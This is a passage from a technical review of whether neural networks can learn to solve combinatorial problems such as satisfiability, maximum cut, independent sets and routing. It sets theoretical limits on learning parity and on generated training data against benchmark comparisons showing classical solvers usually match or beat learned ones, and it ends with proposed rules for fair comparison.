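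The result also has little bearing on graphs with few links. For d = 5, the formula 2·log(d)/d gives 0.64, but an independent set in such a graph can never contain more than half the nodes. When Gamarnik wrote, it was not known whether there is a gap at d = 5, and he thought a network might have some value there.

*The Overlap Gap Property* (2021) presents the gap as a barrier to stable algorithms in general, meaning those whose output changes little when the input changes little. The barrier doesn't apply to unstable algorithms such as Gaussian elimination, where changing one equation can change the whole solution. Gaussian elimination solves random XOR-SAT formulas even when they have the same kind of gap.

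### Whether training finds the algorithm

Here is a small XOR-SAT instance. Each variable is 0 or 1, and 1 + 1 counts as 0:

```
(1)  a + b         = 1
(2)  a     + c + d = 1
(3)      b + c     = 1
(4)  a + b + c + d = 1
```

Adding two equations cancels any variable that appears in both. Adding (1) to (2) gives b + c + d = 0, and adding (1) to (4) gives c + d = 0. Adding (3) to b + c + d = 0 leaves d = 1. Then c = 1 because c + d = 0, b = 0 by equation (3), and a = 1 by equation (1). This method, Gaussian elimination, takes on the order of n³ steps for n variables and about as many equations.

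The same calculation can learn a rule from examples. Suppose a panel has four switches and a lamp. Only certain switches count, and the lamp lights when an odd number of those are on. This kind of rule is called a parity function. Let a be 1 if the first switch counts and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for b, c and d. Equation (1) then represents the observation that the lamp was lit when only the first two switches were on, and the other equations represent three more observations. Solving them shows that the first, third and fourth switches count. For a larger panel, a number of random observations proportional to the number of switches is enough.

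A small network can represent such a rule. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) shows that a single hidden layer of k + 1 units can compute the parity of any k inputs exactly. Finding the weights is the difficult part. Standard training follows the gradient, which gives the change in the weights that reduces the average error fastest. Suppose a network computes the parity of the first and third switches but leaves out the fourth. It predicts the lamp correctly in eight of the 16 possible settings, no better than random guessing. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a nearly correct rule scores no better than a completely wrong one, and the average error gives almost no information about how to change the weights. Elimination avoids this problem because it treats each observation as an exact equation, a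 contrast that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also draws.

Michael Kearns made this precise in 1998 with the statistical-query model, in which a learner can obtain only averages over the data, each with an error of up to τ. As *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) explains, each query can distinguish only about 1/τ² parity rules from the rest. With 100 switches, there are about 10³⁰ possible rules. If τ is one in a million, a query can test about 10¹² of them, so the learner may need around 10¹⁸ queries. If the rule is known to depend on only three of the 100 switches, there are just 161,700 possibilities, and ordinary gradient training can learn rules like that.

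*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) notes that the bound applies to gradient training if the gradients are approximate, because a gradient is an average. Shoshani and Shamir identify two weaknesses in this argument. It lets an adversary choose the errors, which doesn't happen in real training, and it proves only that for every learner some parity function is hard, not that any particular one is.

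Shoshani and Shamir therefore proved a bound for each particular parity function. Its conditions are that:

- the network has one hidden layer of standard units (ReLUs) and starts from random, normally distributed weights;
- all inputs are equally likely;
- training maximises the correlation between the network's output and the right answer, and adds normally distributed noise at every step.

If k inputs matter, the correlation almost certainly ends below e^(−k/18) unless the network's width or the number of training steps is exponential in k. The gradients are so small that the weights drift more or less at random.

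The constants in the theorem are large, so for 2,000 inputs, 2,001 hidden units, 1,000 training steps and noise with a standard deviation of 1, it applies only if the parity function depends on more than 1,700 of the inputs. In practice, training fails on much smaller parity functions. The theorem therefore gives a good explanation of why training fails, but not of the size at which it starts to fail.

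Some methods escape these bounds. Abbe and Sandon showed that gradient training can learn any parity function with a specially constructed network whose training process carries out Gaussian elimination. But someone has to build the elimination in, so this doesn't help anyone who hopes the network will discover it. Another method puts intermediate results in the training data. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) shows that a transformer can avoid the all-or-nothing problem by learning to combine inputs a few at a time. But producing correct intermediate results requires knowing which inputs affect the answer.

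Elimination, however, needs perfect data. If a quarter of the observations are wrong, the sum of ten of them is wrong 49.95% of the time, by the formula that Blum, Kalai and Wasserman give in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. Their method tolerates noise but takes 2^(O(n/log n)) steps. Elimination breaks down on messy data, as defenders of neural networks often say classical algorithms do, but gradient training has no advantage there because the statistical-query bound still applies.

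Parity is an extreme case, and networks can learn some other algorithms. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) studies the path-finding problem from earlier, using transformers in which each layer can triple the distance covered. Training provably finds a correct algorithm, but only with the right training data.

### Whether anyone can supply the examples

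Researchers usually train a network on SAT by showing it formulas labelled "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". Labelling random formulas with a complete solver can take exponential time, so researchers often generate formulas whose answer they already know. For example, they might choose an assignment and then write clauses that it satisfies, or rewrite a few solved formulas in ways that don't change the answer.

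*It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proved that any such shortcut changes the problem. NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly, and coNP contains those in which every "no" has one. A satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, but most theorists believe that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof that they are unsatisfiable, which would mean that NP and coNP are different.

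If a program uses random coin flips to generate labelled formulas in polynomial time, the list of flips for each formula is a short proof of its label, because anyone can rerun the program with the same flips and check that it produces the same formula and label. This works for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, so deciding whether the generated formulas are satisfiable is a problem in both NP and coNP. If the two classes differ, no such problem is NP-hard, and the program must miss some unsatisfiable formulas.

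Yehuda and colleagues tested the danger on the NP-complete problem of deciding whether one database query's results always include another's. They used a theorem prover to label a small set of query pairs, then made 99 altered copies of each pair. After training on 15 million examples, their network was right on 94.2% of new pairs generated in the same way. It did much worse on all 537 million pairs of a certain small size, even though always answering "no" would have scored over 90%, and worse still on a balanced set of large pairs. These test sets also had a different mix of sizes from the training data, so the generator may not have caused the whole drop. Still, anyone who had tested the network only on generated pairs would have thought it had nearly solved the problem.

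"Easier" has a narrow meaning in this theorem, since a problem that is not NP-hard may still be very difficult. A user may also need only the easier version. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (2026) takes advantage of this by generating formulas that resemble a chosen benchmark and have labels guaranteed to be correct without running a solver. The method is orders of magnitude faster than labelling with a solver, and graph neural networks trained on its formulas did better.

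The argument also doesn't apply to 2-SAT, Horn-SAT or XOR-SAT, because a polynomial-time solver can label any instance of those. For 9×9 Sudoku, a solver that takes microseconds can label millions of grids. Representative labelled examples are therefore scarcest where classical solvers are weak. This is a good reason to study networks on solved problems, but it also suggests that learned solvers may struggle on unsolved ones. Yehuda and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover training without labels.

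### Networks that contain a good algorithm

The strongest positive result about graph neural networks concerns a network trained this way. *Are Graph Neural Networks Optimal Approximation Algorithms?* (Yau, Karalias and colleagues, 2023) begins with maximum cut, the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The problem is NP-hard, but in 1995 Goemans and Williamson published a polynomial-time algorithm whose cuts average at least 87.8% of the best possible size.

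Their algorithm first gives each node i an arrow v(i) of length 1. A link between i and j scores (1 − v(i)·v(j))/2, which is 1 if the arrows point in opposite directions and 0 if they point the same way. The algorithm chooses the arrows to maximize the total score, then cuts through the origin with a random plane and groups together the nodes whose arrows fall on the same side.

In a triangle, the best arrows are 120° apart. Each link scores 0.75, for a total of 2.25. The random plane separates one node from the other two, which cuts two links. Every cut corresponds to some arrangement of arrows, so no cut can score more than 2.25, and two is therefore the maximum.

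A program can find good arrows by repeatedly pushing each one away from its neighbours:

```
new v(i) = v(i) − step size × (sum of the neighbours' arrows),
           rescaled to length 1
```

This is the kind of update a graph neural network performs. Yau and colleagues' network, OptGNN, replaces the fixed formula in each layer with a matrix of trainable weights. Some setting of the weights reproduces the original method, and training can adapt them to a particular family of graphs. Training needs no labels because it uses the total score as its signal.

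The same approach works for any problem where the goal is to satisfy as many constraints as possible and each constraint involves only a few variables. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra found a general algorithm for these problems, also based on arrows. The Unique Games Conjecture holds that a certain constraint problem is NP-hard even to solve approximately. If the conjecture is true and P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee than Raghavendra's. Yau and colleagues proved that OptGNN can represent the main step of his algorithm, finding the arrows. An earlier result had shown only that a graph neural network can satisfy half as many clauses as the optimum, which random assignment also achieves on average.

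OptGNN doesn't contradict Gamarnik's theorem, because its guarantee requires more layers for larger instances. For an instance whose description has size Φ, the number of layers is of order Φ⁴/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error. With Φ = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is 10¹⁶ layers, ignoring constant factors. The networks that Yau and colleagues trained were far smaller, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. They also proved that a polynomial number of training instances is enough for good weights to carry over to new instances from the same source, but concede that this doesn't explain why gradient training finds good weights.

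Yau and colleagues found in tests that training improved on the underlying method. On random formulas with 100 variables and 415 three-entry clauses, OptGNN left an average of 5.15 clauses unsatisfied after 0.01 seconds, while ordinary gradient descent on the same arrows left 7.52 after 6.75 seconds. But WalkSAT, a classical local search, left 1.46 in the same time as OptGNN. On maximum cut, the network came closer to the classical solver. On one family of random graphs with 400 to 500 nodes, it cut an average of 2,198 links in 66 milliseconds, while Gurobi, a commercial solver, cut 2,208 with a limit of 100 milliseconds.

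OptGNN can also give an upper limit on the best possible cut, much as the score of 2.25 does for the triangle. Since the network's arrows may not be the best ones, the program has to calculate a correction. In an example with 100 nodes and 1,000 links, its limit differed by about 20 from the one a standard solver found for the arrow problem, and took 0.02 seconds to compute instead of 0.5. This partly answers the objection that learned solvers offer no guarantee about the quality of their solutions.

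### At practical sizes

Most of these theorems concern instances that grow without limit, so they don't settle what a network can solve at a fixed size. All 9×9 Sudoku grids are the same size, and in principle a huge but fixed circuit could store every answer, so the TC⁰ bound doesn't rule out a network that solves them all. For a Horn formula, the number of layers a transformer needs depends on the longest chain of deductions. If that chain is ten steps long, a transformer with enough layers for ten rounds of deduction can solve the formula even if it has thousands of variables.

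The theorems about exact solutions also don't distinguish a network that fails on one formula in a billion from one that fails on half of them. Telling them apart requires testing. Several of the results also depend on unproven assumptions. None depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but its refutation in 2026 shows that widely held assumptions can be false.

In one case, theory predicted the behaviour of trained networks of ordinary size. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to track five objects through a series of rearrangements and give their order after each one. In theory, the number of layers has to grow with the logarithm of the length of the series, and the 2025 paper gives a construction that needs four more layers each time the length doubles. The best trained networks needed about 4.8 more. On the fitted line, reaching at least 95% accuracy takes 12 layers for about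 55 rearrangements and 24 layers for about 310. Making the network wider helped far less, with each doubling of the width adding only about seven rearrangements. An ordinary program can track the objects through a series of any length with a single loop.

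## Head-to-head tests against classical solvers

Researchers test trained networks on instances of ordinary size by comparing them with classical solvers on the same instances. The outcome depends heavily on which solver and instances they choose, as a dispute in 2022 showed.

### The dispute over a greedy rule

Martin Schuetz, Kyle Brubaker and Helmut Katzgraber, three researchers at Amazon, presented a graph neural network for maximum independent set, maximum cut and similar problems in *Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks* (2021). For an independent set, the network gives each node i a number x(i) between 0 and 1, and training lowers the total

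```
− (sum of all x(i))  +  P × (sum of x(i)·x(j) over all linked pairs)
```

The program then rounds each number to 0 or 1, where 1 means the node is in the set. Each node in the set lowers the total by 1, and each link inside the set raises it by P. With P = 2, adding a node that is linked to one already in the set makes the total worse by 1. The program uses no training examples. It starts with new weights for each graph and trains them on that graph alone, so unlike most learned solvers, this network learns nothing from earlier graphs.

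Schuetz and colleagues ran the network on random graphs of up to a million nodes in which every node has the same number of links. They concluded that it "performs on par or outperforms existing solvers". For independent sets, the only solver they compared it with was the Boppana–Halldórsson algorithm, which is so slow that they ran it only on graphs of up to about 500 nodes.

Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, tried the greedy rule of always taking the node with the fewest remaining neighbours. At d = 5, its independent sets were 6% larger than the network's. On a million nodes, greedy on a laptop was more than 10,000 times faster than the network. Other classical methods do much better than greedy on these graphs. Simulated annealing, a local search that accepts some harmful changes early on and fewer later,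 reaches 98.1% of the best known upper bound at d = 5, and the true optimum is probably about 98.7% of that bound. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi argued that nobody should take a new method seriously until it beats greedy, and proposed harder test graphs with d above 16, where the large independent sets form separate clusters that a search has trouble moving between.

Stefan Boettcher made a similar argument about maximum cut in *Inability of a graph neural network heuristic to outperform greedy algorithms* (2022). On random graphs with three links at every node, the network cut about 1.28 links per node, 8% fewer than the best cuts, which have about 1.39. That percentage understates the shortfall, because a random division already cuts half of the 1.5 links per node, or 0.75. The best cuts improve on a random one by 0.64 links per node, and the network missed 0.11 of that, or about a sixth.

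Boettcher found that a program that moves a node only when doing so enlarges the cut did almost as well as the network, although it got stuck after about 0.4 moves per node. He then let the program make another five moves per node, each time moving one of the worst-placed nodes even if the cut shrank. This reduced the shortfall to about 6%.

Schuetz and colleagues replied to both comments. In *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (2023), they argued that the critics had singled out an unrepresentative problem. Greedy methods do well on sparse random graphs, and they agreed that a neural network is "overkill" there. They had used such graphs mainly because these allow large experiments and comparison with theory. Real networks, by contrast, often have hubs with far more links than the average node. On Gset, a standard collection of maximum-cut graphs,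 their neural network had typically come within about 1% of the best local search, and in later work on graph colouring it had beaten greedy methods on some dense graphs. The reply to Boettcher (2023) makes the same argument about maximum cut. Schuetz and colleagues also said they had never claimed to outperform every heuristic.

They had also improved the network. Switching to a standard type of layer called GraphSAGE and raising P from 2 to 10 brought it to 94.7% of the upper bound at d = 3, level with greedy, though it was still slightly behind at d = 5. They also simplified the final check for linked pairs, which had been slow on large graphs. The total running time now grew as n^0.8, compared with n^1.15 for greedy. They expected the network to have an advantage on very large graphs because a graph neural network updates all nodes at once, while greedy has to pick them one by one.

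As the reply points out, testing on one kind of graph isn't enough, and greedy does perform poorly on some others. But at d = 3 the network only matches greedy, and simulated annealing does much better than that, reaching 98.4%. The growth rates are also weak evidence that the network would be faster on larger graphs. Any program has to read the whole graph, which takes time proportional to n, so the network's running time cannot keep growing as n^0.8. Even if it could, and greedy were only 100 times faster at a million nodes, the network would not match greedy's speed until the graph had about 500 billion nodes.

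In *Graph Neural Networks and Maximum Independent Sets*, Marc Lelarge thought that neural networks might have a better chance on medium-sized graphs with recurring patterns and noise, such as missing links. Large random graphs have neither, and researchers have spent decades developing classical algorithms for them.

### Independent sets on more kinds of graph

In *Unrealized Expectations*, Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025) tested newer networks on a much wider range of graphs. Their strongest classical solver was ReduMIS, which combines greedy choices and local search with rules that shrink the graph without losing the best solution. For example, a node with only one neighbour can always go in the set.

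Wu and colleagues tested four learned solvers. LwD and LTFT build the independent set step by step, LwD several nodes at a time and LTFT one at a time. DIFUSCO and DiffUCO are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into an answer. They trained each network on 4,000 graphs, normally of the same kind as the test graphs, which is the most favourable setting for a learned solver. Training could take up to 96 hours on an A100, a powerful data-centre chip, and DiffUCO could use four of them. ReduMIS ran for up to 24 hours on one thread of an ordinary processor. For the greedy algorithm and the networks, they kept the best of 20 attempts.

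The table gives the average size of the sets each method found:

| Graphs | Greedy | ReduMIS | LwD | LTFT | DIFUSCO | DiffUCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, 100 nodes, 10 links per node | 29.3 | 30.5 | 30.4 | 28.6 | 30.3 | 30.0 |
| Random, 1,000 nodes, 10 links per node | 303.3 | 316.1 | 311.3 | 297.0 | 303.9 | 311.7 |
| Random, 1,000 nodes, 100 links per node | 60.6 | 66.6 | 63.9 | 60.9 | 55.4 | 63.6 |
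| Random, 3,000 nodes, 100 links per node | 183.6 | 201.5 | 190.8 | 184.0 | 171.4 | 194.1 |
| Random, 10,000 nodes, 100 links per node | 613.8 | 670.9 | – | – | – | – |
| Unusually hard, 800–1,200 nodes | 39.2 | 43.0 | 32.6 | 38.3 | 36.2 | 38.9 |
| With hubs, 300 nodes | 38.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 41.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

In the third and fourth rows, DiffUCO used networks trained on a different kind of graph, and LwD did not finish training for the fourth row. At 10,000 nodes, none of the four could be trained within the limits, while ReduMIS can handle a million.

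The networks came close to ReduMIS on small, sparse graphs and fell behind as graphs got larger or denser. Greedy sometimes beat them too. LTFT's results on the larger random graphs were within about 2% of greedy's, apparently because it had mostly learned the greedy rule. On the unusually hard graphs, all four networks did worse than greedy. ReduMIS found sets about 10% larger than greedy's in several rows, so the networks had plenty of room to improve on greedy.

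The row for graphs with hubs supports Schuetz and colleagues' objection that greedy is not a universal baseline. Three of the networks found sets of 50 nodes, while greedy found a set of only 38. But ReduMIS also found 50, so someone who already had a good classical solver would have gained nothing from using the networks.

Faster hardware doesn't explain much either. The program iSCO uses a form of simulated annealing with no training and runs on the same kind of chip as the networks. In the fourth row, it found sets averaging 200.4 nodes, nearly as good as ReduMIS and better than any of the networks.

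Wu and colleagues also tried to improve the networks' answers with local search. On random graphs with 3,000 nodes and 30 links per node, this raised DIFUSCO's average from 413 to 443. But a greedy algorithm with the same local search reached 456, and ReduMIS reached 493 without the added local search.

On real-world graphs, the solvers almost tied. For Reddit discussion graphs, which have about 500 nodes and very few links, greedy and LwD both averaged 350.73 and ReduMIS averaged 350.66. For small, dense graphs of scientific collaborations, DIFUSCO averaged 8.75, ReduMIS 8.70 and greedy 8.68. Wu and colleagues concluded that the real-world collections with enough graphs to train on are so easy that they don't separate good solvers from simple ones. On such graphs, the networks' main disadvantage is the computation needed to train and run them.

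This study compared solution quality under generous time limits and did not match the methods' running times. Its results are strong evidence for anyone who wants the largest set and can wait. They are less useful to someone who needs an answer in a tenth of a second, although the greedy algorithm is also fast and often did as well as the networks.

### Satisfiability and colouring

Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi had complained that the field lacked hard standard tests. With seven colleagues, they built one from random satisfiability and graph-colouring problems (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*). Random problems are useful because a single number controls their difficulty. This number is the clauses per variable for 3-SAT and the average links per node for colouring. Almost every large random 3-SAT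 formula has a solution below 4.267 clauses per variable, and almost none does above it. The hard instances are near this threshold.

The difficulty of a test also depends on the type of problem. Classical algorithms can solve random 3-SAT formulas very close to the limit, but no known algorithm gets as close for 4-SAT, where every clause has four entries. Similarly, algorithms get closer to the limit when colouring graphs with three colours than with five. Most researchers who trained neural networks on these problems tested them only on the easier versions.

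The best classical program in the study was Focused Metropolis Search, or FMS, a relative of min-conflicts. It picks a random false clause, then a random variable in that clause as a candidate to flip. FMS makes the flip if it doesn't increase the number of false clauses, and otherwise makes it with probability η^k, where k is the number of false clauses the flip adds. With η = 0.37, the setting for 3-SAT, it accepts a flip that adds one false clause 37% of the time and one that adds two about 14% of the time.

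Skenderi and colleagues tested two well-known networks, NeuroSAT and QuerySAT, on satisfiability, and a recurrent version of Schuetz and colleagues' network on colouring. NeuroSAT and QuerySAT were trained on instances with up to 256 variables. At test time, the number of rounds of message passing grew with instance size, so Gamarnik's theorem about networks of fixed depth doesn't apply.

The table shows the share of solvable instances that each method solved, at sizes up to 256. An instance counted as solvable if any tested program solved it. The lower rows give each method's algorithmic threshold, which is the density up to which it solves nearly all very large instances. Skenderi and colleagues estimated these thresholds from how the success rate changed with size. The best network for satisfiability was QuerySAT, and the best for colouring was the version of Schuetz and colleagues' network.

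| | 3-SAT | 4-SAT | 3 colours | 5 colours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solved by FMS | 99.98% | 95.15% | 99.96% | 80.73% |
| Solved by simulated annealing | 98.75% | 82.61% | 90.25% | 74.54% |
| Solved by the best network | 92.38% | 66.57% | 92.49% | 68.68% |
| Density above which solutions disappear | 4.27 | 9.93 | 4.69 | 13.67 |
| Threshold of FMS | 4.2 | 9.8 | 4.4 | 13.0 |
| Threshold of simulated annealing | 4.1 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 12.6 |
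| Threshold of the best network | 4.1 | 9.1 | at most 4.0 | at most 11.4 |

The networks did well on the easy versions: the colouring network solved more three-colour instances than simulated annealing did, and QuerySAT's threshold for 3-SAT matched annealing's. They were clearly behind on 4-SAT and five colours. Based on the thresholds, FMS should almost always solve a very large 4-SAT formula with 9.5 clauses per variable, while QuerySAT should almost never solve it. At 1,024 variables, four times the largest training size, the networks' success rates had already dropped noticeably, while size affected the classical methods much less.

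The networks were also slow. On 3-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables, QuerySAT took an average of 134 seconds, and FMS took 1.8. For three colours, the best network took 61 seconds and FMS took 0.006. The colouring network is slow because, like the original, it has to train again on every graph.

None of the three networks was a new design, and NeuroSAT dates from 2019, so newer networks might do better. Skenderi and colleagues have published the benchmark, including instances of up to 16,384 variables and FMS's results on them, so others can check whether they do.

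### Maximum cut, where networks come closer

*Graph neural networks and the energetic cavity method for combinatorial optimization* (George and Cantwell, 2026) first compares an ordinary graph neural network for maximum cut with a very simple classical baseline. The baseline gives each node a random number, then repeatedly subtracts from it the average of its neighbours' numbers. This pushes neighbouring nodes towards opposite signs, and the signs determine the two groups. On graphs with 8,192 nodes, networks of the usual depth, up to about eight layers, could not beat this baseline. Networks with 16 layers were competitive with it, but deeper ones did no better than chance.

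The baseline is equivalent to a very deep network with one number per node and fixed weights, so good weights for a deep network exist, but training had failed to find them. When George and Cantwell started training from the baseline's weights instead of random ones, a 256-layer network easily beat the baseline.

George and Cantwell then did the same with min-sum, a stronger classical method. Min-sum estimates how much the best possible score would change if a node switched groups, calculating each node's estimate from its neighbours' estimates. The estimates are exact if the graph has no loops. The network carries out min-sum before training and can learn corrections to it. On random graphs with three links per node, min-sum cut 87.4% of the links, the trained network 92.2%, and simulated annealing with a similar running time 92.1%. On graphs with many short loops, where min-sum's assumption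 that there are no loops fails badly, the figures were 71.3%, 76.9% and 78.3%.

Annealing also improves when it runs longer. When George and Cantwell let the number of steps per node grow with the logarithm of the graph's size, annealing overtook the network. Their comparison excluded training. They concluded that learned solvers might suit a fixed type of problem with a strict time limit, which they called "a very narrow use case". Other networks did worse. Two of them took over 1,000 times as long as annealing and found poorer cuts. A third, ANYCSP, found good cuts but was over 500 times slower.

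The strongest recent result in favour of networks is in *Fast Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Parallel Oracles* (Soleymani, Karalias and colleagues, 2026). The network produces many different lists of node scores for the same instance at once. A simple rule turns each list into a valid solution, and the program keeps the best one. For maximum cut, the rule puts nodes with positive scores in one group and the rest in the other. For problems that require choosing k nodes, it picks the k nodes with the highest scores.

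On 35 Gset graphs with 800 to 10,000 nodes, the network's cuts were on average 0.87% smaller than the best published ones, and it took 0.207 seconds per graph. ANYCSP's cuts were 0.95% smaller and took more than 800 times as long to find. The network also beat Gurobi, a general-purpose commercial solver, when Gurobi was limited to one second. But breakout local search, which is designed for maximum cut, came within 0.22% of the best published cuts in one second and 0.14% in ten. Soleymani and colleagues did not run it for 0.2 seconds, so it is unclear which method is better at that speed.

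The densest-subgraph problem is to find the k nodes in a graph with the most links among them. On 12 real-world graphs, some with millions of nodes, the neural network found the best solutions on average of any method compared, and took about 13 seconds, while the fastest rival took about a minute. It had trained only on random graphs with 500 nodes, so neural networks don't always fail on unfamiliar instances, though they usually do.

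On maximum coverage, which means choosing k sites that together serve as many customers as possible, the result is almost the reverse of Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi's. With 50,000 sites and k = 5,000, the network reached 95% of greedy's coverage in 0.025 seconds, while greedy took 253 seconds, about 10,000 times as long. On these large instances, the network was compared only with greedy. Simply taking the 5,000 sites with the most customers would be another useful comparison, since it needs no network and hardly any time.

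The same approach failed on quadratic assignment, the problem of placing facilities so that those with heavy traffic between them are close together. The network took 0.036 seconds and produced solutions 26.4% worse than the best known. A classical search from 1991 came within 0.04% of the best known in one second.

### Routing and real-world instances

Researchers have trained more networks on routing than on almost any other constraint problem. In 2022, Liu and colleagues compared three of these networks with three leading classical solvers on travelling salesman problems with up to 10,000 cities. Two of the classical solvers found the optimal tour in every test with 50 or 100 cities. The networks' one clear advantage was that POMO, which builds a tour stop by stop, used less time and energy on small random maps. That advantage disappears if the user wants better tours than POMO can find.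 The networks also did worse when the cities were in clusters, as real cities often are.

*Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that neural solvers still struggle with unfamiliar instances. It reviewed 344 methods and tested representative ones on new kinds of instance without retraining. Many did worse than always going to the nearest unvisited stop, the rule that Bengio and colleagues had described as poor. Many also did worse than random insertion, which adds the stops in random order, each where it lengthens the route least.

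In *FrontierCO*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 16 methods that use machine learning on eight problems, including routing, scheduling and choosing sites for facilities. They took the instances from competitions and public collections rather than generating them at random. The easy sets contain once-difficult instances that the best classical solvers can now handle within an hour, while the hard sets contain instances that are still open or take a great deal of computation to solve. Every method had one hour per instance, and they counted a failure to return a valid solution as a gap of 100%.

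The results of a neural network called LEHD depended heavily on the choice of instances. On the standard benchmark of random maps, its tours were 0.72% longer than the best ones. On FrontierCO's travelling salesman instances, its average gap was 10% on the easy set and 77% on the hard set. Feng and colleagues measured gaps slightly differently, and some of the 77% comes from failures. LEHD adds one city at a time, and it did not finish the largest instance, with 10 million cities, within the hour. It is reasonable to count this failure against LEHD, because someone with 10 million cities needs a solver that can finish.

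Many of these methods include some classical search, which raises the question of whether the network contributes anything. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the network from two of them. DIFUSCO, which also has a version for the travelling salesman problem, uses 2-opt to improve its tours. GCNN guides the choices of SCIP, a general optimisation program, and Feng and colleagues tested it on facility location. The gaps on the easy sets were:

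| | Travelling salesman | Facility location |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classical part alone | 20.09% (2-opt) | 6.50% (SCIP) |
| With the network | 4.19% (DIFUSCO) | 3.22% (GCNN) |
| Best classical solver | 0.03% (LKH) | 0.00% (Gurobi) |

Adding a network to a weak classical solver clearly helps, but switching to a stronger classical solver helps far more. Feng and colleagues note that it is unclear whether networks would bring similar gains to a strong solver.

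Feng and colleagues also used the Steiner tree problem to test what kind of structure networks can learn. The goal in this problem is to connect certain nodes of a graph with the least total edge weight, passing through other nodes if that helps. They trained one network to predict the useful extra nodes on graphs laid out on a map, and another on graphs with no such layout. The first learned quickly, but the second made no progress. On a map, you can usually tell a lot about the best solution from nearby points, which may be why networks have looked better on routing than on general graph problems.

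A method beat the best classical solver in two cases, on the easy independent-set instances and on the hard delivery-routing instances. Both times, the winning solver was an ordinary program written by a language model.

### The energy cost of training

Most of these comparisons leave out training. A network that has cost a lot to train may still be worthwhile if it then solves enough instances cheaply. Afifi (2026), in *An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers*, calculates how many instances that takes:

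```
                             training energy
threshold = ─────────────────────────────────────────────────────
            classical energy per instance − network energy per instance
```

The threshold applies only if both solvers meet the same standard of quality. If the network uses at least as much energy per instance as the classical solver, there is no threshold, because it never makes up for the energy used in training.

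Afifi studied delivery routing, where a fleet of vehicles with limited capacity has to serve a set of customers. The classical solver was hybrid genetic search, which keeps a collection of solutions, combines pairs of them, and improves the results by local search. To qualify, a solver's routes had to be less than 5% longer than the best known routes, both on average and in at least 95% of cases.

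For instances with 50 customers, training one network on a workstation took 4.62 million joules. The trained network then used 6.60 joules per instance, compared with 40.69 for genetic search given ten seconds per instance. The network therefore saves 34.09 joules per instance and must solve about 135,000 instances (4,620,000 / 34.09) to offset the energy used in training. A company that solves 1,000 a day would reach that number after four and a half months.

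But ten seconds is far more than genetic search needs to meet the 5% standard. Afifi also ran the comparison with only the stopping point changed, ending genetic search after ten rounds. Its routes were then 1.96% longer than the best known ones on average, compared with 1.78% for the network, and it used 0.184 joules per instance. The network uses 36 times as much, so it can never make up the energy used to train it.

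This result depends on the 5% standard. With 100 customers and a 10% standard, the fastest version of one network used 0.119 joules per instance, while the most energy-efficient genetic search that met the standard used 0.407. The network now saves energy on each instance, but so little that it would have to solve about 103 million instances to offset the energy used to train it. At 1,000 instances a day, that would take over 280 years. The company would also have to restart the count whenever it retrained the network, for example because its customers had changed.

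Liu and colleagues had also stopped their classical solvers early and still found that POMO used a tenth of the energy. The two studies are compatible because Liu and colleagues looked at single tours rather than fleets, used different hardware, and chose classical solvers designed to find near-perfect tours. An efficiency advantage over one classical solver may therefore not hold against another.

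Training used 4.62 million joules, or about 1.3 kilowatt-hours, which is roughly what an electric oven uses in an hour. Afifi's figure covers one successful training run and leaves out the experiments needed to design the network. Even so, training energy is a weak objection for problems of this size. A stronger objection is that the network used more energy than a brief classical search on every instance it solved.

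### What makes a comparison fair

These studies suggest some rules for anyone who wants to compare a network with a classical solver:

- Include both the strongest classical solver and a trivial one. The strongest shows whether anyone should use the network. A trivial one, such as greedy, shows whether training has produced more than a few lines of code would.
- Prepare both sides equally. If the network trains on a set of instances, tune the classical solver's settings on the same set. Liu and colleagues did this for LKH with an automatic tool, which generally took much less time than training the networks.
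- Let both sides use their hardware fully. Networks solve many instances in parallel on a graphics chip, so Liu and colleagues ran their classical solvers on 32 processor threads. FrontierCO allowed only one processor core per solver and gave the networks a graphics chip as well. This favours the networks, which makes their losses there more convincing.
- Fix the quality standard first, then find the cheapest way for each side to meet it. Afifi chose the settings for the short genetic search on 256 instances and tested them on 512 others, so that they did not just happen to suit the test. If users' time limits vary, report results at several limits.
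- Measure errors from a sensible starting point. An 8% shortfall in the size of a cut sounds small until one subtracts what a random division achieves.
- Use instances that can tell good solvers from bad ones, including some larger than those in training. For someone with a specific application, the best test is their own past instances, even if these are easy.
- Run the method without its network. If the results hardly change, the classical part was doing the work.

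Few of the studies follow all of these rules. Skenderi and colleagues did not include a greedy program, for example, and Afifi tested only one problem at two sizes. A researcher who only wants to study the network can accept that it performs worse than the classical solver, but still needs a trivial baseline to know whether the network has learned anything worth studying.

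## Networks trained on Sudoku

Ordinary programs solve every 9×9 Sudoku grid without training, nearly always in a fraction of a second, and a network can at best equal that. Researchers keep training networks on Sudoku anyway, and in 2026 two companies used it to promote new kinds of AI model. Most of these people want to know whether a network can carry out a long series of deductions without a mistake, and few want a Sudoku solver for its own sake.

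### Why researchers choose Sudoku

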